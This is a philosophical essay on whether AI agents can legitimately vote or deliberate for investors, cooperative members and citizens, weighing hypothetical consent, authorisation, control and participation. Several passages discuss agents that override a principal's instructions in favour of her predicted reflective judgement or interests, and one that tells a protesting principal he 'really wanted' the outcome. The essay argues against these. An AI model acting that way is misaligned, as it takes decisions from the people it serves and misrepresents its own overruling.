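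The premise is more plausible when somebody else casts the vote. The investor does nothing on the day, so something must connect the vote to her. The assumed connection is a match between the vote and her judgement, but it could instead be her earlier decision to give the agent the power to vote. If that decision is enough, whether the agent represents her judgement, behaviour or interests matters much less than the argument implies.

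The premises also leave out expressed preferences. If the investor tells her agent to support the report, her instruction expresses her judgement more directly than any prediction does. Votes count even when people cast them in haste, so haste alone seems a weak reason for a defender of the premises to discount instructions.

Premise 3 shows only that behaviour is sometimes a poor guide. An investor who has read every company's papers for twenty years leaves a voting record that expresses her judgement quite well. The complaint about checking is fair, since the record can't show why she voted as she did. But a dispositional agent often works from the same record, and its predictions are harder to check than a behavioural agent's. If unverifiable claims can't make a vote legitimate, then dispositional representation can't make it legitimate either.

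### Agreements nobody made

The argument depends most on premise 2, which treats a judgement the investor would reach as though she had reached it. Philosophers have long argued about a similar move in political theory. John Rawls based his theory of justice on an imaginary contract, asking what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or convictions. Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". (He is not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism.)

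Suppose two people are playing poker and find in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Telling him that he would have agreed to do so before the game is no use, because he didn't agree to it. The real argument against him is that throwing in the hand is fair, whatever he would have said.

Suppose the investor's agent defends its vote by saying that she would have supported the report after reading the papers. Dworkin would take this as a roundabout way of saying that there are good arguments for the report, in which case the agent should simply show her those arguments. This is a little unfair to the agent, because two sensible investors can read the same papers and disagree. Her hypothetical support is therefore evidence of her opinion, which we couldn't infer from the report's merits alone, but it is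 only evidence and doesn't commit her to anything.

Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify it, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. His will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time, so he lost nothing by not being asked. The investor's agent, by contrast, can ask her, and if it asked tonight, before she had read anything, she would tell it to vote with management. Dworkin's exception is therefore better suited to an agent that predicts what an unreachable principal would say now than to one that predicts what she would say after reflection.

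In Dworkin's other example, a man who doesn't know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. In the investor's case, the imagined judgement is better informed than her real one, so she has less reason to resent it. But Dworkin's point still applies, because what a person would accept in one set of circumstances doesn't bind her in another.

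David Estlund takes a more radical approach in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005). He defines authority as the moral power to require someone to act by telling them to. Consent theories hold that nobody has this power over a person who hasn't consented to it. Estlund points out that these theories disregard consent given under duress, for example, but never disregard a refusal. He proposes sometimes disregarding a refusal too, if it is morally wrong. In his example, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is under her authority anyway, just as if he had agreed. If she sends him for bandages when he correctly thinks water is more urgent, he should normally still obey.

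Estlund calls this normative consent. It does little to legitimise the investor's agent, because she does nothing wrong by refusing to have one. Even if she did, the agent's power would come from what she morally ought to accept rather than from what she would endorse on reflection. Estlund's theory is also about the duty to obey, so it might explain why shareholders who lose a vote must accept the result. But casting somebody's ballot for her is more like touching her, and Estlund accepts that a person's refusal to be touched normally stands even when it is wrong. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that normative consent has too few of the virtues of real consent to establish even a duty to obey the state.

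### Alienation and sovereignty

David Enoch, who challenges idealisation, still thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) first answers the poker-game objection that only the reasons for agreeing matter, not the hypothetical consent itself. An unconscious patient might accept a transfusion because she fears death, because she loves her family, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. Her doctor needs to know only that she would accept it, not why, so her hypothetical consent matters apart from her reasons for it.

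This answer works for the idealisations "if she were conscious" and "if she were informed". It works less well for "if she were rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what there is good reason to accept. A dispositional agent that imagines the investor reading the papers is therefore easier to defend than one that imagines her with the fully coherent desires that Michael Smith's theory requires.

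Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist with a religious objection, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the patient who fears needles, but finds it much more troubling to treat the Christian Scientist. She wants to have the desire behind her refusal, and that desire is central to her idea of who she is. The other patient may regard his fear as alien and want to be rid of it. Treating people against their deep commitments alienates them from their own lives, and hypothetical consent can show that a treatment avoids this.

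But autonomy also includes having the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but if he insists, the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can't satisfy sovereignty, which depends on who actually decides.

He thinks politics is largely about sovereignty. A dictatorship would be better if its policies matched everyone's deep commitments, but it would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that accounts that base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

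This is a convincing objection to premise 2. Suppose a company casts votes for 10,000 investors without asking them, and each vote fits that investor's deep commitments. The company has alienated none of them, but it has made 10,000 decisions that were theirs to make.

The benefit of avoiding alienation also depends on the subject of the vote. The investor would support the emissions report if she spent an afternoon reading about it, but her support might be mild and have little to do with who she is, so she might not mind much if the agent voted the wrong way. She could be horrified if it did so on assisted dying. Predicting what people would endorse is therefore most valuable on questions that involve their deepest commitments, but those are also the questions they are most likely to want to decide for themselves.

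Sovereignty leaves room for small corrections. Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have written a wrong note in her score. Correcting it may respect her decision, because she presumably meant to write something else. But if she insists that the note is right, correcting it can't respect her sovereignty, even if it makes the piece better by her own standards. Likewise, if the investor writes "yes to proposal 4, the emissions one" and the emissions proposal is number 5, her agent can reasonably vote for number 5. If she replies that she meant number 4, the agent should vote for number 4.

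### Ruling in the name of the real self

Isaiah Berlin gave a darker version of this worry in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Some philosophers divide a person into a higher self, which is rational and sees what is truly good, and a lower self, which is ignorant or ruled by passion. If freedom means obeying the higher self, a ruler who claims to know what it wants can force people to do things and tell them they are free. Berlin granted that coercing someone for his own good might occasionally benefit him. But he condemned the further claim that, because the person's higher self has chosen it, it isn't coercion.

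In the widower's case, this goes beyond the ordinary charge of paternalism. An interest agent that votes for the move can admit that it went against his wishes because it thought he would be safer, and he can then argue about the danger. A dispositional agent that votes the same way could tell him that he really wanted to move. If he protests, it can treat the protest as another sign that he hasn't reflected enough, so nothing he says now will count against its claim.

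An agent that overrules a competent person for his own good is paternalistic, whether it represents his reflective judgement, his behaviour or his interests. A dispositional agent can be worse than an openly paternalistic one, because it denies that it is overruling him. Neither objection applies if he asked the agent to vote as he would after visiting the new building.

Defenders of dispositional representation could reply that Berlin was attacking people who thought there was one rational way to live, whereas an agent that works from each person's commitments might tell different people different things. This is a good reply if the agent does work from those commitments and gives way when its principal rejects the result. But the developer chooses R, the process of reflection that the agent simulates, and may choose the same R for everyone. If the investor's conclusion depends on which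 of two essays she reads first, whoever chooses the order substitutes their judgement for hers. According to premise 4, interest agents have this same fault, so it can't be a reason to reject them but keep dispositional agents.

### Appointing an agent

Suppose the investor writes to her agent: "For the next year, vote for whatever protects my pension. Tell me before each vote, and I'll stop you if I disagree." The agent tells her that it will vote against the emissions report because the report would cost her money, and she lets it. She would have disagreed after an afternoon's reading, but the vote still seems legitimate because she knew what she was asking for and could have stopped it.

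People already make arrangements like this. *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy* (Flanagan 2024) points out that a lawyer can't sue without the client's consent, but a trustee may sell property over the beneficiary's objections. Elected politicians have some of a trustee's independence. Flanagan imagines a bill on, say, abortion that a narrow majority of citizens oppose. A few legislators talk at length with their constituents and give great weight to their views, but still conclude that the public interest requires the bill, and it passes with their votes. Flanagan thinks they may have acted democratically. If so, a vote in people's name can be democratic even if it goes against their considered judgement, and premise 1 is false.

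The legislators had to defend their votes in public and face another election. This means that authorisation and accountability make their votes legitimate, rather than a match with their constituents' reflective judgement.

An agent that matches everyone's reflective judgement perfectly still can't legitimately cast their votes if nobody gave it that power, just as a pollster who can predict every ballot can't. But an investor can make a behavioural agent's votes legitimate by telling it to vote as she usually does.

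Defenders of the argument could more plausibly require the investor to think carefully about appointing the agent, but not about every vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly traces political legitimacy to informed consent. This requirement is reasonable, since she is much more likely to have time for one careful decision than for hundreds. But it requires her to actually reflect, so a prediction of what she would think on reflection can't satisfy it. It also leaves her free to choose whether the agent represents her reflective judgement, her behaviour or her interests.

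Her consent can also fail if she is badly mistaken about the agent. Estlund suggests that someone who lends his car has still consented if the borrower secretly plans to change the radio station, but arguably not if the borrower has no driving licence. An agent that words its reasons in a way she wouldn't is like the borrower who changes the station. But if she asked for a trustee to protect her pension and the underlying model tends to vote by its own politics, her mistake is more like not knowing about the missing licence, and the model's developer should have told her.

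Tech Policy Press's *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* describes a proposed measure, agentiality, that combines these requirements. It is the degree to which an AI system is actually authorised to represent its user ably. But a single score could hide whether a system lacks ability, like a clumsy agent with a clear mandate, or authority, like an excellent digital twin that nobody appointed.

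Some appointments should be void even if the person making them fully understands them. Estlund observes that if sincere consent were always enough, people could make themselves slaves by agreeing to it, and most people reject this. Giving an agent all of one's votes for life, with no way to take them back, is much milder, but it also uses one free decision to remove all the later ones.

The power to revoke must also be usable in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes regimes that hold regular elections without massive fraud, but where the people in power abuse state resources and keep the opposition out of the media. Citizens have the legal right to vote the government out but little chance of doing so. The investor would be in a similar position if the company that provides her agent also controlled what she learned about the agent's votes. She also can't withdraw a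 vote after the ballot closes, so she needs advance notice of important votes.

The threat of dismissal also works differently on an AI agent. The agent has no career to protect, so the threat affects only the company that sells it. Jane Mansbridge contrasts two ways people can get a representative to do what they want. They can watch closely and punish failures, or they can choose someone who already shares their aims and mainly ask for explanations afterwards. The second way therefore looks attractive for AI agents, but it requires the investor to know what the agent will aim at. The trustee experiments suggest that even a model's developer may not know this without testing the model.

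### Control and resemblance

The political philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes responsive from indicative representation. According to *“Representation and Randomness,” Part One* (2010), a blog post on his work, a responsive representative does what a person wants because that person can direct it, while an indicative representative does so because it was chosen to act as that person would have acted if present. A randomly selected citizens' assembly is indicative. If it resembles the country closely enough, its conclusions suggest what the country would conclude, although most citizens can't tell its members what to do.

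A digital twin is also indicative, since its makers build it to resemble one person. A dispositional agent is indicative too, but it resembles the person she would be after reflection. An interest agent doesn't have to resemble her. None of them is responsive unless she can direct it, and giving her that power doesn't require changing what the agent represents. For example, an interest agent that stops when she tells it to gives her more control than a perfect twin that doesn't.

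An investor can have a flawless twin and still lack control over how it votes. A defender of twins might say that the twin already responds to her, since its prediction and vote change if she changes her mind about the report. But if the company that runs the twin could retrain it tomorrow to favour management, and she couldn't prevent this, her wishes guide its votes only for as long as the company lets them. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time, and the investor depends on the company's goodwill in the same way.

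In *Varieties of public representation*, Pettit assumes that representative government exists to give the people control over government. On that assumption, resemblance is useful but can't replace control. An investor might sensibly prefer an agent that resembles her because she will have to correct it less often.

Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, helps explain why the two are so easy to confuse. "Represent" can mean acting for someone or portraying something as something. When the agent's records describe the investor as a person who trusts boards, they portray her, accurately or not. When the agent votes, it acts for her, which requires some standing to act on her behalf, and a more accurate portrait doesn't give it that standing.

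### What the other voters can accept

The investor's authorisation is enough to justify her agent's acts to her, but the result also binds people who never appointed the agent. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* quotes Pettit, who says a democratic state requires "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share". People can see this equality in ordinary voting, because each person decides how to mark the ballot and each ballot counts once. An AI that reads what people have written and gives numerical weights to their preferences may treat them equally, but they can't easily check whether it does.

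Thomas Christiano makes this idea central to his theory of democracy. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that justice requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way that they can see for themselves. People disagree about how to live together, and their judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. If some people's views about the common good simply prevailed, the others could reasonably think that society was treating their interests as less important. Giving everyone an equal say lets people see that they are being treated as equals, even while they disagree.

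By this standard, interest representation is the worst target to impose on people. Citizens disagree about what is good for a person, and a single model of welfare would settle that question for all of them. Imposed dispositional representation treats people equally in one sense, because it applies the same process of reflection to everybody. But people also disagree about what good reasoning involves, and most of them couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the process. Imposed behavioural representation does better because outsiders can check it, but the checks may reveal inequality. The models that Gudiño and colleagues trained on Brazilian voters predicted graduates and liberals more accurately than other people, so some citizens would be represented more accurately than others.

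If citizens choose their own agents, however, each person still has one vote, and everyone can see this. She might use her vote to appoint a trustee, just as she might use it to follow a party. Public equality then seems to permit all three targets, provided that everyone has access to agents of similar quality. In the investor's fund, votes depend on the amount invested, so her agent's vote can be properly authorised without giving small investors the equal say that Christiano has in mind.

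Flanagan raises a problem for this kind of view. He counts Christiano among the proceduralists, who hold that a decision is democratic because of how people made it, whatever it contains. If equality means equal influence over which law passes, an elected legislator who votes against the majority has too much influence, and only delegates are acceptable. But people could equally choose to elect a monarch if equality only means equal influence over the procedure.

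AI agents make the second possibility less far-fetched. Suppose 60% of citizens freely appoint trustees that run on the same company's model. On any question where the model's leanings outweigh the information it has about individuals, those trustees will vote together and win. That company's model would then determine the law, even though every appointment was voluntary. Flanagan treats the dilemma as a reason to prefer theories that also judge democracy by the quality of its decisions. A more modest response is to limit the appointments, for example by making them expire after a year and capping the share of votes that any single model can cast.

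*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) is more pessimistic. It argues that even if AI representatives work well, somebody must still choose a rule for combining their judgements, and it doubts that people who lose under that rule could reasonably be expected to accept the result. This objection is serious when agents bargain in private or a model merges their views into a single statement. It is weaker when agents cast ordinary ballots under a rule that already applied to people, because the losers have no new rule to accept. They may still want to know that a real person stood behind each vote against them. Public records of who appointed each agent, and on what terms, would help.

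*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that agents who know their users' preferences could take part in lawmaking for them, and that the law would then fit people's actual interests better than when elected representatives have to guess. But preferences and interests can conflict, and this suggestion doesn't settle which an agent should follow when they do. The paper also says that we might not want AI to replace human participation entirely, even if every agent served its user faithfully.

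Lebrun's *The Artificial Voter* asks when an AI should have voting power in politics. He proposes to examine why anyone should have a vote, and whether an AI could meet those standards better than a person in some settings, perhaps by handling more information or representing future generations. He then considers objections that might override an AI's claim to a vote, such as that people might manipulate it, that it might be less accurate about some groups than others, or that it might bypass public debate. Legitimacy may also require that citizens can revoke its power and demand a justification for what it does.

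The investor's agent is easier to defend, because it uses her vote and doesn't need one of its own. She can revoke its power, and it owes her a justification. An agent for future generations has no principal who could revoke its power or demand a justification, so it is much closer to Lebrun's artificial voter. The public would have to appoint it, question it and be able to remove it, even if it were right about what future people would endorse, which nobody alive could confirm.

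### The investor's vote

The table shows how the investor's agent should vote on the emissions report if only her reflective judgement counts, and how it should vote if her authorisation counts.

| What she told the agent | If only her reflective judgement counts | If her authorisation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she never appointed it | For | It may not vote |
| "Just vote with the board" | For | Against |
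| "Vote the way I would if I'd read the thing" | For | For |
| "Do whatever is best for my savings" | For | Against |

If only her reflective judgement counts, what she says makes no difference unless it changes what she would endorse on reflection. She could give any of the three instructions, or none, and the agent would vote the same way, which is hard to call self-government.

Ronald Dworkin's and Enoch's arguments rule out voting on her behalf when she never appointed the agent. Estlund's theory would allow it only if she had a duty to accept the agent, and she has no such duty. Berlin's warning applies most clearly when she has said "Just vote with the board". If the agent votes for the report anyway, it shouldn't tell her this was her own choice. Pettit's view allows the agent to follow any of her three instructions, as long as she can see what it is doing and change it.

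The agent can still use its prediction as a reason to ask her, since she may have been thinking only of routine appointments when she told it to vote with the board. It could write, "The board opposes this report. I think you might support it if you read the papers. Shall I still vote against?" If she doesn't answer before the ballot closes, it should vote against, because that is the only instruction she has given. If she never appointed the agent, the fund's managers keep the vote, even if the agent can predict what she would want far better than they can.

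## Would a perfectly faithful agent make the citizen's own participation unnecessary?

Suppose the investor has appointed an agent that she can dismiss at any time and that never makes a mistake in representing her behaviour, her reflective judgement or her interests. She could reasonably ask why she should ever read a ballot again.

For a shareholder, there may be no good answer. The question matters more to the members of the widower's housing cooperative, or the citizens of a country, because they have to live together under whatever they decide. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* discusses César Hidalgo's plan for augmented democracy, in which citizens' personal bots would negotiate laws with one another and leave politicians with less to do, or nothing. It also cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans, but only 31% of British respondents, supported replacing at least some politicians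 with AI.

People who think citizens would still need to take part make three arguments. The first is that citizens form their political views by taking part, so they would stop developing views if agents took part for them. The second is that citizens owe each other reasons, which an agent can't give or hear on their behalf. The third is that many people judging independently make better decisions than a group of agents would. Making agents perfectly faithful addresses some of these arguments better than others.

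### Forming a view by taking part

Lechterman's most basic objection to Hidalgo's bots is that they leave out public debate. Many democratic theorists think people work out what they want by exchanging reasons with others, which helps them tell a prejudice or a passing impulse from a view they would stand by.

Lazar and Manuali divide this objection into two parts in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2025, previously titled *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*). An agent that works from an initial survey treats its principal's preferences as fixed, but a designer can solve that by having the agent ask again. The experience of meeting people who disagree is harder to replace. Lazar and Manuali think that seeing a question from an opponent's point of view, and changing one's mind because of it, is valuable in itself and because it may lead to a better vote.

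Suppose that at the cooperative's meeting a neighbour in a wheelchair explains that she has left her flat only twice since the spring, because two people have to carry her down the stairs. The widower came to vote against the move, but after hearing her he votes for it. A perfect behavioural agent can't determine how to vote until somebody decides which behaviour counts, since he would vote no if he stayed at home and yes if he went. A perfect dispositional agent casts his considered vote, which is yes, even if he stays at home, provided that its R, the process of reflection it simulates, includes meeting the neighbours.

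But he is still at home, opposed to the move and unaware of how his neighbour lives. When he learns how his agent voted, he may feel betrayed. If he had gone to the meeting, he would have understood the reasons for that vote as well as casting it, and he might have offered to help carry her down in the meantime.

*Politics Cannot be Simulated*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, bases a theory of civic life on this difference. It contrasts aggregating citizens' preferences with forming citizens. The Athenian Assembly met about forty times a year, and most male citizens spent a year on a council chosen by lot. A few administrators could have decided faster, but the essay argues that the main purpose was to produce people capable of governing themselves. Alexis de Tocqueville similarly thought that juries were slower than judges and made more legal errors,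 but taught jurors to take responsibility for their actions. If he was right, a machine that always reached the correct verdict would be no substitute for a jury, because citizens would not learn that responsibility.

Athens is an awkward model, though, because only about 30,000 of its 250,000 to 300,000 residents had political rights, and the essay acknowledges that the Assembly once voted to slaughter the people of Mytilene, a city that had revolted. Thucydides reports that the Athenians held a second debate the next day and narrowly reversed the decision. Perfect behavioural agents would have voted for the massacre on the first day, while perfect dispositional agents might have spared the city at once, but only by working out arguments that nobody had yet made.

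A smaller claim about participation has better evidence. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) report in *Position*, a paper on AI and public deliberation, that people who join organised deliberative forums learn facts, change their views in response to evidence, and become more willing to accept results they didn't want. These forums involve structured discussion, whereas marking a ballot can take two minutes. So a citizen who would only have marked a ballot loses little of this if an agent votes for her, but she loses more if it goes to a meeting she would have attended.

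### Reasons that citizens owe one another

A person can have settled, well-considered views and still owe an explanation to the people her vote will bind. In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) asks whether an AI could be a proper partner in this exchange. He imagines Citibot, a publicly owned chatbot that is patient, well informed and at least as good as people at discussing politics. He thinks it would still fall short because, unlike a citizen and Citibot, two citizens who argue about a law could have been in each other's position, can both be punished for breaking it, and cannot switch each other off.

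Pressly's objection is to AI as a discussion partner. It is weaker against an AI representative, which acts for a real person who must live with the result. The neighbour's agent, for example, argues for a lift because somebody needs one.

Suppose, however, that the neighbour speaks to the widower's agent, which understands her perfectly and changes his vote. That is enough if she only wanted his vote, but not if she wanted him to know how his refusal was harming her. If she had sent an agent too, neither person would have listened to anyone. The widower's agent could pass on her message and ask whether he would talk to her. That would help a good deal, but it would take up the time that the agent was supposed to save.

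This duty to explain and listen can't apply to every vote. People who vote by secret ballot don't have to explain themselves to anyone, and no citizen could listen to millions of others. The duty is much more plausible in a building with forty flats than in a national referendum, where people mostly hear each other's reasons through politicians, journalists and friends.

Pressly counts everyday arguments, such as those on a bus or at a family dinner, as part of democratic deliberation. Agents wouldn't prevent these arguments, but he worries that people who get used to patient, articulate machines will lose their tolerance for stubborn and confused fellow citizens, just as smartphone users find an old keypad maddening. He admits the result is unlikely to be catastrophic. The evidence is indirect, since it includes a study of students who wrote essays with a language model, not of citizens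 who used one to discuss politics.

Lechterman describes another possible loss. Some philosophers value democracy because it lets people see their society as something they have made, and they think people would feel alienated from a world ruled by an AI, even if it ruled well. The widower has more reason to feel this way about an agent that serves his interests against his wishes than about one that votes as he would have voted. Lechterman leaves open how much this matters, and suggests that many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice.

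### What independent judgements are worth

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that agents would preserve democracy's ability to reach good decisions. The Condorcet jury theorem explains part of that ability. If 101 people vote between two options, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better one, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

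If each person had a perfect behavioural agent, the agents would cast the same 101 votes and the majority would be right just as often. The theorem is therefore no objection to perfect fidelity of this kind, but it shows how much a small departure from it could reduce the majority's accuracy. Suppose the agents all run on one model, which produces its own answer to each question and is also right 60% of the time. Each agent has a 30% chance of voting for the model's answer instead of its principal's. Any single agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only about 62% of the time. When the model is wrong, each agent has only a 42% chance of voting for the better option, so the majority is usually wrong too.

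A more accurate model would do less harm, but if it were right 90% of the time, the majority would be right a little over 90% of the time, which is still worse than the people managed without it. Real voters aren't independent even without a model, since they read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. A shared model would therefore do the most damage where people's own errors were least alike.

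Lazar and Manuali add that democratic politics does more than count judgements. It also pools what different people know, exposes it to criticism, and gives some of them the chance to propose something new. Suppose the widower's sister lives in the new building and has told him that its lift was out of order for six weeks last winter. An agent that interviewed him about his preferences might never learn this, because it isn't a preference. To be perfectly faithful in a discussion, an agent would have to know everything relevant that its principal knows, including things he hadn't realised were relevant.

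Current agents may also agree too easily. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented people drafted rules for groups of AI agents. The discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. The study also cites earlier research in which agents with different political positions drifted towards their model's views as they debated. Real people might have disagreed for longer, and some of their disagreements might have been important.

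### A will that people form by deciding

Even if every agent reported its principal's views perfectly, it might not be clear what the group wanted. Suppose seven members of the cooperative have three options: staying in the old building, installing a lift there, or moving. Four members rank staying first, the lift second and moving last. Two prefer the lift, then moving, then staying. One prefers moving, then the lift, then staying.

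| Counting rule | Stay | Install a lift | Move | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 4 | 2 | 1 | Stay |
| Two points for a first choice, one for a second | 8 | 9 | 4 | Install a lift |

Both rules are defensible, and no further information about the seven members would show which result was the cooperative's real will. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025; also circulated as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*) uses an example with these numbers to argue that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure that produces it. People's preferences also depend on the options they see and how they are asked. For example, they may vote differently in public than in secret.

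Revel and Pénigaud conclude that any picture of the collective will should guide decisions rather than settle them. People must be able to examine and reject it. A system presented as embodying exactly what the people want could be used to silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

Their argument is about AI that summarises a group's opinions, but it has a consequence for personal agents too. An agent that reports a will formed beforehand reports only what one person thought before the group had finished working out its options. If nobody suggests installing a lift until halfway through the meeting, the widower may have no view about it for his agent to report. A perfect dispositional agent could work out what he would think, but the other members would then be debating a position he had never taken.

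This doesn't give people's own votes an advantage in principle, because the result of an ordinary election also depends on the counting rule. An election does have a rule that everyone knows and a date when people can vote again, but agents could cast ballots under the same rule and timetable. Revel and Pénigaud's argument is a much stronger objection to a government that continuously read citizens' wishes from their agents and acted on them without holding a vote.

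### What agents would replace

So far the agent has been compared with an active, thoughtful citizen, but most people are not like that. Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8 to 13% of people accept an invitation to join a citizens' assembly. Lazar and Manuali concede that elected politicians often represent people badly and that agents might track voters' preferences more closely. They think the experiment is worth running, although they conclude that AI representatives seem a bad idea on first principles.

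A faithful agent doesn't reduce the participation of a citizen who never votes or discusses politics. It may even prompt her to think about politics if it messages her twice a year about the questions that matter most. Cosmos Institute would reply that elections already treat citizens mainly as sources of preferences, and that agents would make this harder to change. That is a fair criticism of modern democracy, but it gives the non-voter no reason to refuse an agent unless refusing would lead her to do something better.

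It is harder to know what active citizens would do. Someone who goes to meetings mainly because nobody else will might stop going once agents attended. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which groups did worse when members could delegate their votes to other people than when everyone voted or when members could simply abstain. Participants struggled to judge who would make a good delegate. A perfect agent would remove that difficulty, so the experiments are more relevant to choosing among imperfect agents.

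Having agents consult the people they represent about important questions answers part of the objection. The widower's agent could vote on the colour of the hallway and leave the question of the move to him. But if it consults him only by private message, he still won't meet his neighbour. On a question like the move, the agent would do better to tell him when the meeting is, explain what others are likely to say, and ask whether he will go.

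Elected representatives also argue with each other in public, where voters can watch and change their minds. Agents might not do this. They could publish transcripts of their discussions, but hardly anybody would read them if thousands of agents negotiated at once.

### Helping people speak for themselves

Enríquez and colleagues think AI should help citizens express and understand views, without speaking on their behalf or drawing conclusions for them. It could translate a discussion, summarise thousands of comments, or suggest a politer way to make a point. They cite an experiment in which suggested rewordings improved conversations between political opponents without changing anyone's policy views. In another, people's positions became less extreme after an AI asked them to explain the arguments for those positions and gave them no new information.

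This approach keeps the benefits of taking part, and the widower's neighbours would hear from him directly. But people still have to turn up. An AI that explains the cooperative's finances in plain English helps residents who would have come anyway and been confused, but not those who can't come because they work nights.

It can also be hard to tell helping someone speak from speaking for them. An AI that rewrites every sentence of a resident's letter may be mostly speaking for them. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* places tools on a spectrum from those that strengthen people's abilities to those that substitute for them, and notes that one tool can do both in different settings. A drafting tool might let a resident who is new to the language take part for the first time, while a fluent neighbour who used it every time might get worse at explaining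 himself.

Agents and assistance can also work together. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) proposes using AI to run hypothetical discussions, with people or on their behalf, to support human judgement rather than replace it. The cooperative could have its members' agents debate the move a week before the meeting and send everyone the best arguments. The widower would then arrive knowing that somebody was likely to mention the stairs.

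### What participants preferred

*Scaling public input* also tested how people feel about sending an agent. In the main experiment, 746 American adults each went through three processes, in random order, for dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and giving people ownership of their data.

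In direct discussion, the participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing invented people. In the pluralistic agents process, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate. In the single AI process, one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews, and wrote the budget alone.

Most participants preferred to take part directly. When they compared the three processes at the end, they rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the questionnaire that participants completed after each process, but the same calculation gives lower figures when applied to the study's other satisfaction results.

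| Measure | Standardised gap between single AI and direct discussion | Share that agents recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.30 | 82% |

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. Perceived accuracy also explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between direct discussion and discussion through agents, which suggests that more faithful agents would not have closed it. One participant complained that she had no agency in the discussion despite the interview, and a better copy of her opinions would not have changed that.

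The experiment slightly supports the claim that people form views by taking part. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after sending an agent, a small but statistically significant difference. The interview may have made people think, and some of the change in both cases may come from people answering the same question slightly differently the second time.

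We can't learn much from the study about what citizens owe each other, because nobody in it spoke to another person. Participants split evenly on whether they would rather send an agent or hold a discussion with other people, though some may have imagined the discussion as an argument they would hate. The topics also required no training to discuss, whereas the researchers expect agents to be most useful when the subject is technical or the relevant information is private.

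### Unequal influence among agents

A process can seem fair to people without being legitimate. The fairness questionnaire covered, among other things, whether the process had upheld ethical and moral standards. Participants could judge how politely the agents behaved and whether their own agent spoke up for them, but they couldn't easily see whether some agents had more influence than others. Voters might likewise rate a rigged election as fair if they hadn't noticed the rigging, or rate a fair election badly because they lost. Perceived fairness still matters because people are more likely to accept a decision if they trust how it was made, but it can't show that they ought to accept it.

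The researchers measured influence separately, in 5,947 simulated discussions between agents for invented people. If a person would give priority i a share pᵢ of the budget and the group gives it gᵢ, her influence score is

100 − ½ Σ|pᵢ − gᵢ|

Suppose she wants to split the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so her score is 80. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying models to see what raised the score.

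| What varied | Effect on the person's influence |
|---|---|
| Longer messages | More |
| More cooperative manner | Less |
| Stating the preferred budget in numbers | More |
| Stating it in numbers and exaggerating | More, but less than without exaggeration |
| Speaking later in the round | More |
| More analytical arguments | No significant effect |
| Underlying model | Most with Claude Opus 5, least with Mistral Large |

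With so many discussions, even small effects can be statistically significant, but none of these differences, including how much a citizen says, gives anyone a better claim to the money. The effect of model choice is particularly worrying because richer citizens could pay for the model that gets better results, though the differences between models were smaller when the researchers repeated the test using only Google's Gemini models.

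Some of these advantages would disappear if everyone used them, since agents can't all have the last word or a larger share of the same budget. But until then, people who know how to instruct their agents would gain at the expense of people who don't. Participants seem to have seen the danger, as 80% were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system. They also had a reason to join in, because those with less cooperative agents had a stronger preference than the average participant for sending an agent over taking part directly.

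Human discussions favour confident speakers and people of high status. Perfect fidelity would not solve this problem, and it could make it worse. An agent that copied the behaviour of a shy, agreeable woman would write short, agreeable messages, and she would lose influence just as she does in person. Agents that write under aliases could remove some of the advantage of confidence and status, but only if they don't copy how their principals argue.

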